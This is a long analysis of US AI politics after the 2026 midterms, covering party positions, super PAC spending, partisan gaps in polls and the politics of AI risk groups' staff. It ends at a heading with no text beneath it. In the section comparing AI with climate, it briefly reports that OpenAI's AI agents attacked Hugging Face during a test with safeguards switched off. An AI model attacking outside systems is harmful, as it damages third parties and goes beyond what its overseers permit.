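Trump still opposes binding rules. In September 2026 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. He later wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

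Some Republicans want stricter rules than he does. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has introduced a bill that would impose new liability requirements on AI developers and operators. Other Republicans defend state laws. Republican-led Texas passed a bipartisan AI law that forbids developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He criticised a proposal to override state laws for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

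Republicans in Congress have also broken with the administration over its decision to partly allow sales of advanced AI chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to this year's defence bill. Republicans can support this limit on AI companies as a matter of national security without accepting a general case for regulation.

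### What Democrats plan to do

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House to the Republicans' 173. In December 2025, Jeffries had avoided taking a position on preemption, as Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reported. A year later, most Democratic proposals would let states keep stricter rules than the federal ones.

Democrats agree that AI needs more regulation but disagree about how much. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before companies release new models, and mandatory reports of safety incidents, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* (2026). Representative Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants to address AI's risks without undermining innovation, according to NDTV Profit's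 *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* (2026).

Others would go much further. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI development. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also introduced a bill for a moratorium on new data centres. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that some Republicans have joined Democrats in proposals to slow AI development, but that lawmakers have no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

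Republicans and Democrats sometimes choose the same remedy. Like Hawley, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants to make AI developers more liable for harm. Her draft bill would let people sue when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it.

Trahan is also leading the main attempt at a joint bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Their draft, published in June 2026, defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covered cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). So at least two influential members of Congress, one from each party, could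 agree on which severe harms a law should address.

They introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The bill would have stopped states from adding new requirements for these developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

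On 19 November, after the Democrats had won the House, Trahan published changes that would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed. For example, if the federal law gave companies three days to report an incident, a state could require a report within one day, which the original bill would have blocked. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. In that case, a bill with sponsors from both parties would become a Democratic one, largely because of a dispute over state powers.

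Also in November, House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and a Texas Republican, Nathaniel Moran, as co-chairs. It has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and to advise Congress when AI systems malfunction.

### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited money if they do not coordinate with candidates, did most of the AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes who funds them and what they want. One of them, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 and favours light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna.

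Public First wants binding safety rules for the companies building the most advanced models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending that money on elections, although the company's chief executive and some of its researchers also gave money to the network's super PACs. Each network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

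Published totals for the two networks vary widely. The table uses fundraising totals from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and spending totals from NDTV Profit (2026). The last two rows use Gage's and CNBC's counts of reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The CNBC count appears in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, and the table combines CNBC's figures for primaries and general elections.

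| Measure | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | More than $140 million by April 2026 | $80 million | Axios; Scripps News |
| Total election spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million | NDTV Profit |
| FEC reports to 20 October | About $34 million | $39 million | UA.News |
| FEC reports to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million | Gage |

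The industry's supporters raised more, but the groups that want stricter rules apparently spent more on candidates. Both fundraising totals include money the networks had not spent on elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) points out that Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported only $50.3 million to the FEC. A group's own total can include money raised by affiliated organisations and unpaid pledges. Brockman, for example, withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested.

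The FEC counts in the table cover only spending for or against candidates for federal office. They leave out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida. They also leave out general ads about AI policy by the networks' nonprofit arms, which can run them without naming their donors. But adding up every committee's payments can count the same money twice. Public First gave $3 million to another committee that supported Scott Wiener, a California Democrat, and that committee would report the money again when it spent it.

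Even counts based on FEC reports disagree. CNBC's total for Leading the Future is about $6 million higher than Gage's, even though it stops more than two weeks earlier, so the two probably included different groups or payments. Gage's total for the other side also includes newer committees that are separate from Public First. Committees can also correct their filings, and Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the database Gage used then replaces the old figures.

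The most expensive contest was a June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost 39% to 35%. Sledge counted $50.7 million in spending on primaries by the two networks. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

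Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported candidates from both parties. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to the campaign-finance site Citation Needed. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, but the Bores race accounts for nearly all of that difference. In one Florida district, its Democratic committee backed Jared Moskowitz in his primary, while the Republican committee of Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, backed his eventual opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won.

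Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 41 of 48 races for Congress, with two undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Those backed by Public First won 10 of 17. Leading the Future's record looks better mainly because it favoured safe seats. Gage lists three competitive general-election races in which it backed a candidate, and all three candidates were Republicans who lost. Public First's Democrats won in November, but most of its Republicans lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was an exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, so it is hard to tell from these results whether voters rewarded or punished candidates for their positions on AI.

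Campaign money also did not reliably determine a candidate's position. After Leading the Future spent heavily on Donalds, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, said after the election that he wanted federal guardrails.

Newer groups took a more partisan approach. Democratic organisers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from technology workers, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Another group, Tomorrow Together, has a leader from Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Together, the two groups opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat in the general election, and all ten lost. Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes it hard to credit the groups' spending with the defeats. Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group, supported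 three Republican candidates for the Senate, who also lost.

### Factions and data centres

Gage sorts the people active in AI politics into six factions, which don't match the two parties neatly. Her "Tech Right" consists of investors and executives who think regulation helps large companies and China. Of the six, it is closest to Trump's policy, but it also pays for Democratic campaigns. As of June, the three candidates who had received the most support from Leading the Future were all Democrats, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*. One was Representative Ritchie Torres of New York, who had introduced a bill to encourage AI innovation.

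The Tech Right's main opponents within the Republican coalition are "MAGA Populists", supporters of Trump's movement who distrust large technology companies and often oppose data centres. They had no super PAC of their own in 2026. "AI Populists", who are mostly aligned with the Democrats, also object to the power of technology companies. They want Democrats to be the party that stands up to tech companies, and they want the industry's donations to embarrass any candidate who benefits from them.

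The "AI Safety" faction, which includes Public First, is more concerned with catastrophic harm and thinks both parties must take responsibility for preventing it. Gage's two remaining factions are "AI Ethics", which does not spend money on elections, and "Pragmatists", who focus on the wording of bills.

Opposition to data centres unites the two populist factions. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. In South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate race against the Republican Darline Graham, whom she called "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million supporting Graham.

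Nationally, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose in both parties between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed from 18 points to 15, but a change that small could be due to chance.

The gap between the parties was much wider in Georgia, at 32 points. Georgia voters may differ from the country as a whole, but pollsters there also asked a different question. They asked about building more data centres for AI, while Annenberg asked about construction near the respondent's home. Some Republicans may accept data centres in general but not want to live next to one. If so, the parties would agree more in a vote on a local data centre than on a national moratorium.

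Democrats and Republicans may also oppose data centres for different reasons. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a wider gap than on jobs or privacy. Opponents in Georgia mentioned the environment, local quality of life, and water and electricity use. A Republican who opposes a local data centre because of its effect on the neighbourhood may have no interest in an environmental campaign against AI, or in rules on how companies train their models.

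## Which warning signs can AI risk groups measure, and what do they show?

AI risk groups can track at least seven signs. At the end of 2026, they suggest that caution about AI has begun to lean Democratic but that AI has not divided the parties as climate change did. The two parties' voters disagree much more about how the government has handled AI than about whether AI will do harm, and the industry's main political network still supports candidates in both parties. The signs from politicians are more worrying because Democrats who may run for president are talking about technology far more often and the main bipartisan safety bill may lose its Republican sponsor.

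The list of warning signs is inferred from very few cases, mostly climate change, and anyone who chooses signs after the event will tend to pick whatever happened to change. A proper test would check whether the same signs also appeared on issues that never became partisan. Without that test, groups can use the signs to decide what to watch, but not to estimate how likely a partisan split is.

### Leaders, activists, then voters

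Issue evolution theory, which the political scientists Edward Carmines and James Stimson developed in the 1980s to explain how race came to divide the parties, suggests that some warning signs should appear before others. First, politicians take clearly different positions. Activists then move towards the party that agrees with them. Ordinary voters notice the difference later, and over many years their views and party membership come to match, partly because new voters replace old ones. On race, the turning point came around 1964, when a Democratic president signed the Civil Rights Act and the Republican nominee, Barry Goldwater, voted against it. Carmines and Stimson thought that most issues never go through this whole process.

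Climate change roughly followed this order, since Congress divided before voters did. But the political scientist Eric Schickler has since argued that on race itself, many voters and state parties had begun to change by the 1940s, well before national leaders did. AI risk groups can therefore reasonably look at Congress first, but if they watch only Congress, they could miss a change that began elsewhere.

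The table follows the theory's order, from politicians to activists and donors to voters.

| Sign | What to count | When it moved on climate | Reading for AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and sponsors | Republicans' share of a bill's supporters, compared with their share of the chamber | 1980s and 1990s | Mixed |
| Vocabulary and bundled causes | Phrases one party uses far more than the other; groups' positions on unrelated issues | Think tanks' sceptical documents from 1996; unrelated causes mostly after 2008 | Rising |
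| Donations | How each side's money divides between the parties | Early 1990s to 2012 | Industry money fairly even; some newer safety groups strongly Democratic |
| Pledges, primary threats and advertisements | Signatures, challengers and spending, by party | 2008 to 2010 | Active in both parties |
| Staffing | Employees' earlier work for each party | After 2000 for scientists' donations; unknown for groups' staff | Unknown |
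| Party gap | Answers to one question with unchanged wording | From 1997 | Moved towards Democrats by 2025; steady on regulation during 2026 |
| Gap among attentive voters | The party gap among people who follow the issue, minus the gap among those who don't | Between 1997 and 2010 | Unknown |

Two rows in the table, the pledge against climate taxes and scientists' move to the Democrats, don't fit the theory well. Both came after voters had begun to split along party lines, so they would have been poor early warnings on climate.

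### Votes and bill sponsors

In the 2009 House vote on the climate bill, Republicans cast 41% of all the votes but only 4% of the votes in favour. Dividing 4 by 41 gives a score of about 0.1. A score of 1 would mean that Republicans made up the same share of the bill's supporters as of everyone who voted. A group can calculate the same score for a bill's sponsors. Republicans will hold about 40% of the seats in the new House, so a bill would score 1 if two in five of its sponsors were Republicans.

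The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the ban on state AI laws would also score about 1. But that vote was partly about states' powers, so it is weak evidence of how Republicans would vote on rules for AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, which began with one sponsor from each party, is a better test. Its score will start at zero if Lori Trahan, a Democrat, reintroduces it without Jay Obernolte, a Republican.

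Even that could be a false alarm, because Obernolte objects to letting states go beyond the federal rules but may still favour the rules. A group can guard against this by scoring Republican support separately for each kind of measure, such as incident reports, outside audits, liability, preemption and limits on chip exports. If support drops only for bills that leave states free to add rules, the parties are divided over federal power more than over AI. Leaders of the new Democratic majority may also bring up bills mainly to embarrass Republicans, which would lower the scores even if Republicans' views stayed the same.

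Membership lists can overstate bipartisan support. The House Climate Solutions Caucus admitted equal numbers from each party, yet only four of its 43 Republicans voted against the 2018 resolution condemning a carbon tax. The new AI caucus has a Republican among its three co-chairs, but this is weak evidence of bipartisan support until its members vote.

It is unclear whether votes on AI will follow the pattern of votes on climate. Republicans in the 1990s could oppose climate policy by opposing a Democratic president, but Republicans who want binding AI rules in 2027 will have to oppose a president of their own party. But several Republican critics of the industry hold powerful offices. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) describes Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, as among the loudest supporters of state regulation. So the parties could split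 over AI in Congress while some Republican states continue to pass AI laws.

### Words and bundled causes

Politicians' language can change long before Congress votes. A group can measure this by collecting press releases from both parties and comparing how often each uses a phrase. If a phrase appears in 60 of 1,000 Democratic releases and 10 of 1,000 Republican ones, it is six times as common in Democratic releases.

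Half of this work has been done. The firm Upswing examined nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Mills and Curi report that these Democrats' mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases between January and mid-October 2026. Technology became the second most common subject of the releases, after jobs and the economy. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate suggests that such messages can make Republicans more sceptical, even if Democrats don't intend this.

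But Upswing counted mentions of any technology issue, including bans on phones in schools, and only those by Democratic politicians. Republicans may have increased their mentions just as much. Upswing also did the work for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation. Reset Tech's American director says Democrats are gaining an advantage on an issue that either party could once have claimed.

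President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", a word climate sceptics have long used, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Republicans in Congress repeating the word would be a stronger warning sign. Trump's earlier order against "woke AI", which Common Dreams mentions, is less relevant because it concerned political bias in AI systems, which has little to do with severe harm.

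Bundling is easier to count, because groups publish their positions. Some of the subjects a group might add would also bring a wider party gap than others. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm the environment and 16 points more likely to expect it to harm jobs. The gap was 9 points on both privacy and children's safety online. The October poll in The Pulse of NH shows an even wider gap on economic inequality, which 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans called a high risk of AI. Most people in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems.

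A group that campaigns against AI-driven inequality is more likely to sound Democratic than one that campaigns against AI-enabled hacking. Such a campaign is not necessarily mission creep, however, because job losses are a direct effect of AI, whereas immigration had little to do with the Sierra Club's original cause. AI may also become tied to other issues sooner than climate did, because data centres already connect it to electricity bills, water and land.

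### Donations, pledges and primaries

By July 2026, Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, had devoted about 56% of its spending in support of candidates to Republicans. The oil and gas industry gave Republicans a similar share of its political contributions, three-fifths, in the early 1990s. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers one network's independent spending and the second covers an industry's contributions. But a nearly even split is little guarantee of future balance, since the oil and gas industry's Republican share reached about nine-tenths within two decades.

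AI companies and their executives also fund both sides of the argument over regulation. This often-cited difference from climate is only partial, because large companies were divided over cap-and-trade too, and House Republicans still voted against it almost unanimously.

Industry money tends to go to whoever holds power. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so AI companies may soon give them more, and the industry's tilt toward Republicans could disappear even if the parties still disagree on AI policy. Donations from AI safety groups are a more useful warning sign because the groups can influence them. Public First has a committee for each party, but two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat in November. That ratio may reflect which seats were competitive in a Democratic wave year, but this would be a weaker explanation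 if the ratio held over several elections.

For pledges and primary threats, the amount spent matters less than which party the contests take place in and who wins them. In 2010 the decisive contests were inside the Republican Party, and the politicians who survived learned that supporting climate action was politically dangerous. The most expensive AI contest of 2026 was a Democratic primary, in which the industry's network helped to defeat Alex Bores. If Democrats had already settled their position on AI, the industry would have had less reason to fight there.

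Some evidence suggests that Democratic voters might punish politicians who side with the AI industry. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, reported by Common Dreams, 61% of Democratic voters said that trying to block state AI rules would count against one of their party's members of Congress, while 15% said it would count in the member's favour. But polls like this easily give false alarms, because people asked about a single issue tend to exaggerate how much it would affect their vote. When Puck (2026) asked voters in April for the biggest issue facing the country, 1% chose AI and another 2% put it second. The exit poll in November found much higher interest, but it asked about AI and data centres directly rather than listing them among other issues.

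A pledge would be the clearest warning sign of this kind, because it lists its signers and outlasts an election. By the end of 2010, no Democrat in Congress had signed the climate tax pledge. An AI pledge, for or against regulation, would be much less alarming if members of both parties signed it.

### Staffing

Groups can measure the partisan balance of their policy staff without a survey by counting how many have worked for Republican politicians or conservative think tanks and how many for Democratic politicians or liberal think tanks. Outsiders can roughly check that balance using staff members' political donations in federal records. Neither measure seems to have been published for AI risk groups as a whole. Nobody appears to have counted environmental groups' staff this way either, so the climate record isn't much help.

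Small teams can look one-sided by chance. If a group hires 12 people from a pool split evenly between the parties and ignores politics, it will still end up with a split of nine to three or worse about one time in seven. A count across ten groups would be more informative than a count within one, and the record of new hires over several years would be more informative than either.

Staff members' political leanings are also a weaker warning sign if outsiders never notice them. A think tank's researchers might all vote for Democrats while Republican congressional aides keep asking for their advice. Counting the group's meetings with each party's offices would show whether it had lost access.

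### How large must a change in the party gap be?

Poll results are the easiest warning sign to find, but also the easiest to misread. In the AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times described, the parties differed by about 25 points on whether AI was developing too fast. The poll (AP-NORC Center, 2026) included 1,066 Democrats and 669 Republicans, counting independents who lean towards a party as members of it. The margin of error was 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, meaning that about 95 of 100 such samples would give a result within that distance of the true figure.

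Errors in the two figures can add up or partly cancel out, so the margin on the gap is larger than either margin but smaller than their sum. To calculate it, square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

√(4.3² + 4.7²) = √40.58 ≈ 6.4 points

The true gap is therefore probably between about 19 and 31 points. The newspaper gave only approximate shares for each party, but even if the gap in the sample was 22 points, the range would be about 16 to 28. The parties almost certainly differed on this question.

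A change in the gap is harder to establish because both surveys have sampling error. If AP-NORC repeated the question with a sample of the same size, the margin of error on the change would be √(6.4² + 6.4²), or about 9 points. A gap that appeared to grow from 25 points to 33 might not have grown at all. AP-NORC's July poll had only 1,165 respondents, and if the second survey were that size, the margin would exceed 10 points.

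The partisan gap over whether global warming had begun grew from 1 point in 1997 to 33 in 2008, or about 3 points a year. At that pace, the change between two surveys as large as AP-NORC's would take about three years just to equal the margin of error. AI risk groups therefore have a practical reason to watch politicians as well as polls.

Interviewing the same people twice measures a change in opinion more precisely than interviewing a new sample each time. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points between spring and summer 2026. Treating the two rounds as separate samples gives that rise a margin of error of almost 5 points. Comparing only the 1,241 people who took part in both rounds reduces the margin to about 3.5 points.

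### Why different questions can't show a trend

Comparing Pew's June 2025 poll with AP-NORC's poll 15 months later can't establish that the parties split rapidly over AI, because the two pollsters asked different questions. Pew found Republicans and Democrats almost equally concerned about AI in daily life, while AP-NORC found a 25-point gap. Pew asked how people felt and let them say they were equally concerned and excited, which 38% of adults did, according to Pew Research Center (2026). AP-NORC asked whether development was too fast, too slow or about right. Someone can have mixed feelings about chatbots and still think companies are moving too quickly.

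A question Pew asked in February 2026 is a closer match for AP-NORC's. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of adults gave that answer, almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. But the two questions still differ, because Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose.

Other polls from 2026 show how much the gap depends on the question and the pollster:

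| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Democratic share minus Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service, March | Light regulation of AI companies is a bigger risk than strict rules that might help China to lead | 42% | 48% | −6 points |
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 points |
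| Same poll | High risk that AI causes human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 points |

On the question from Napolitan News Service (2026), Republicans were 6 points more likely than Democrats to favor caution, though in a poll of 1,000 voters that difference could be chance. YouGov (2026) asked about speed less than four months before AP-NORC and found a gap of only 5 points. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer as the midterm campaign intensified. But the polls also grouped respondents differently, which could also have affected the result. YouGov reported independents separately, while AP-NORC counted those who leaned towards a party with that party. In the same month as AP-NORC's poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that opinions on AI didn't closely follow party.

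Two polls about inequality are just as hard to compare. In December 2025, Fox News reported that more than four in ten members of each party expected AI to widen the income gap, and called this rare bipartisan agreement. Ten months later, the ABC poll found a 30-point gap between the parties on whether AI created a high risk of greater inequality. The parties may have moved apart, but the questions also differed. The first was about what would probably happen, and the second was about how serious the risk was.

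Pew's question about concern and excitement is a better guide because Pew has kept it the same. In 2023 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, but by June 2025 Democrats were 1 point more likely. This 14-point shift is larger than the usual two-year shift on climate. Pew asked the question again in June 2026, so that survey's party figures are the natural next comparison.

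Some of that movement may be a reaction to the change of president. In Annenberg's summer survey, the parties differed by 22 points on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, but by only 5 points on whether AI's effect on the country would be negative (41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected this). The second gap would probably be wider if the parties disagreed mainly about AI itself.

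Age could cause another false alarm. Gallup (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Young adults usually lean Democratic, so growing worry among them would widen the party gap even if Democrats and Republicans of the same age changed their views equally. Comparing the parties within each age group would show whether this had happened.

Older poll questions are also worth repeating word for word. In Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. A 2024 poll in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* found that 75% of each party preferred a careful approach over racing ahead. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned both polls, favours caution, and its wording may have encouraged agreement. But the same wording would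 probably have the same effect again, so a new gap between the parties would still be evidence that their views had diverged.

### Attentive voters

If party cues are shaping opinion, people who follow AI news should divide more along party lines than people who don't. Guber found that this was true of climate change by 2010, but that in 1997 the people who knew little about it were the most divided. This warning sign seems to appear late, after attentive people have learned each party's position.

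Annenberg asks people how much they have heard about AI. In the summer, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount. Its published tables show opinions by party and by how often people use AI, but not by party and how much people have heard together, so they can't show whether the gap between the parties is wider among people who have heard more.

One survey would be too small anyway. Only about 120 Democrats and 145 Republicans in the sample had heard little or nothing about AI. Calculated as before, the party gap would have to be roughly 18 points wider among people who had heard more than among these respondents to exceed the margin of error. McCright and Dunlap combined ten polls on climate and found that the party gap differed by 15 points between college graduates and other people. To detect a similar difference on AI, a group would need to combine several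 surveys that asked the same questions.

An apparent effect of political cues might also come mostly from people's own experience with AI. People who hear a lot about AI tend to use it more, and their views may come from what it does for them at work. AI could differ from climate change in this respect, because few voters had a comparable way to judge the climate for themselves. Comparing people who use AI equally often would help separate the effects of experience from those of politics.

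### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, suggests that AI may be an easier problem than climate change because only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. Rules for a few developers would burden ordinary voters less than a tax on energy. An earlier essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, adds that safety measures would cost very little compared with rebuilding the world's energy system. If some Republicans doubted climate change because they disliked the remedy, they should have less reason to doubt AI's dangers.

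That holds for testing and incident reports, but much less for a long pause. AI could bring large benefits, but nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, as the climate campaigner notes. CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, while also wanting development to slow down. A proposal to stop AI could therefore divide the parties in a way that a proposal to test it would not.

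People inside the AI industry also admit the danger more often than people in the oil industry did. A politician who calls the risk a hoax contradicts some of the executives who build the technology. But voters may not trust those executives. In the Demand Progress poll, only 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted technology companies to give safety enough priority.

Harm from AI can be recent and easy to see. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many people took this as a warning, but the climate campaigner expects the concern to pass, as it does after extreme weather. People are shocked, others offer a reassuring explanation and the news moves on. Some people have already played down the Hugging Face attack by pointing out that safeguards were deliberately switched off for the test. Groups could ask Democrats and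 Republicans the same questions after each incident, since it would be more serious if the parties disagreed about what happened than if they differed in how much they worry.

Scientists agree less about AI's dangers than about warming, and AI risk has no equivalent of the global temperature record. Scientific agreement on climate did not stop the parties from dividing. With less agreement on AI, voters may depend even more on politicians they trust, which would make party leaders' positions more influential than they were on climate.

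Republicans also stopped being more worried about AI than Democrats after their own party won the presidency. Voters' views on AI may therefore still depend partly on who holds power, and Republicans could become the more worried party again if a Democrat takes office in 2029. If Democrats stayed just as worried under their own president, that would be better evidence that caution about AI had become part of their party's identity.

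## Should AI risk groups recruit and ally across both parties?

Groups that want a federal law on AI risk need allies in both parties until at least 2029, because they need Republican votes in the Senate and a Republican president's signature. It is less clear that each group needs a politically mixed staff. Nobody has tested whether hiring Republicans wins Republican votes, and separate conservative and progressive groups could press for the same law.

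### Who works on AI risk now?

No survey covers the politics of everyone who works on AI risk. The closest substitute is a survey of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies many of the field's researchers and donors. Of the 2,078 people who answered in 2024, 70% leaned left, 12% placed themselves in the centre, 7% called themselves libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. The respondents were volunteers from many countries and may not represent the movement. In an analysis of American respondents to these surveys, 77% leaned left and 2.1% leaned right. Their youth explains little of this imbalance, since Democrats outnumber Republicans by only about two to one even among the youngest American adults.

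A group that recruits from such a pool will usually end up without conservatives, even if it ignores candidates' politics. If 2.1% of candidates lean right, ten random hires have an 81% chance of including no one who does. If 4.5% lean right, the chance is 63%.

Donations also lean towards Democrats. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees to political campaigns by the end of March 2026. About a third went to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, both Democrats. But both men wrote state AI laws, so the donors may have cared more about AI than about party.

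The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* claims that donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic have made $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats. The total includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, technology billionaires who support Democrats for many reasons besides AI. The Bull Moose Project is a conservative advocacy group, and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* notes that it shares an address and financial connections with an institute overseen by President Trump's former chief of staff. The group's figure for Dustin Moskovitz is harder to dismiss. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finances much of the work on AI risk through Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, and by the group's count he has given $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans.

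### Fellowships and their critics

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years. It has more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that nine fellows went to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones. Republican offices are evidently willing to take fellows, though the placements don't show how the fellows vote. TechCongress, a similar programme, sends equal numbers to each party.

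Horizon received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to their host offices.

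The Washington Examiner's main example is Jim Banks, a Republican senator who hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway, since many Republicans want to keep such chips from China. But the suspicion is still a problem, because a Republican who hosts a fellow may have to explain where the fellow's salary came from.

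Conservatives also run their own programmes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* trains about 20 people at a time over eight weeks of lunches and dinners. Its alumni include staff of the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Todd Young. R Street, a free-market think tank, offers congressional staff a *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, hosts a team from the Foundation for American Innovation, and MATS's *FAI AI Team* lists developing conservative AI talent as one possible project.

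These programmes let AI risk groups meet conservatives, but they don't produce reliable allies. The programmes also cover energy, the family and competition with China, and a fellow may finish more sceptical of regulation. Aiden Buzzetti, an alumnus from summer 2025, is president of the Bull Moose Project, whose report attacks fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving.

Public First has tried to include both parties in its leadership. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded its nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Having leaders from both parties does not answer the group's critics, who care more about its funding. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports a suspicion that Anthropic, the group's main funder, supports rules that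 would benefit Anthropic. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* makes a friendlier complaint about the group's undisclosed donors.

### Did partisanship pay for environmentalists?

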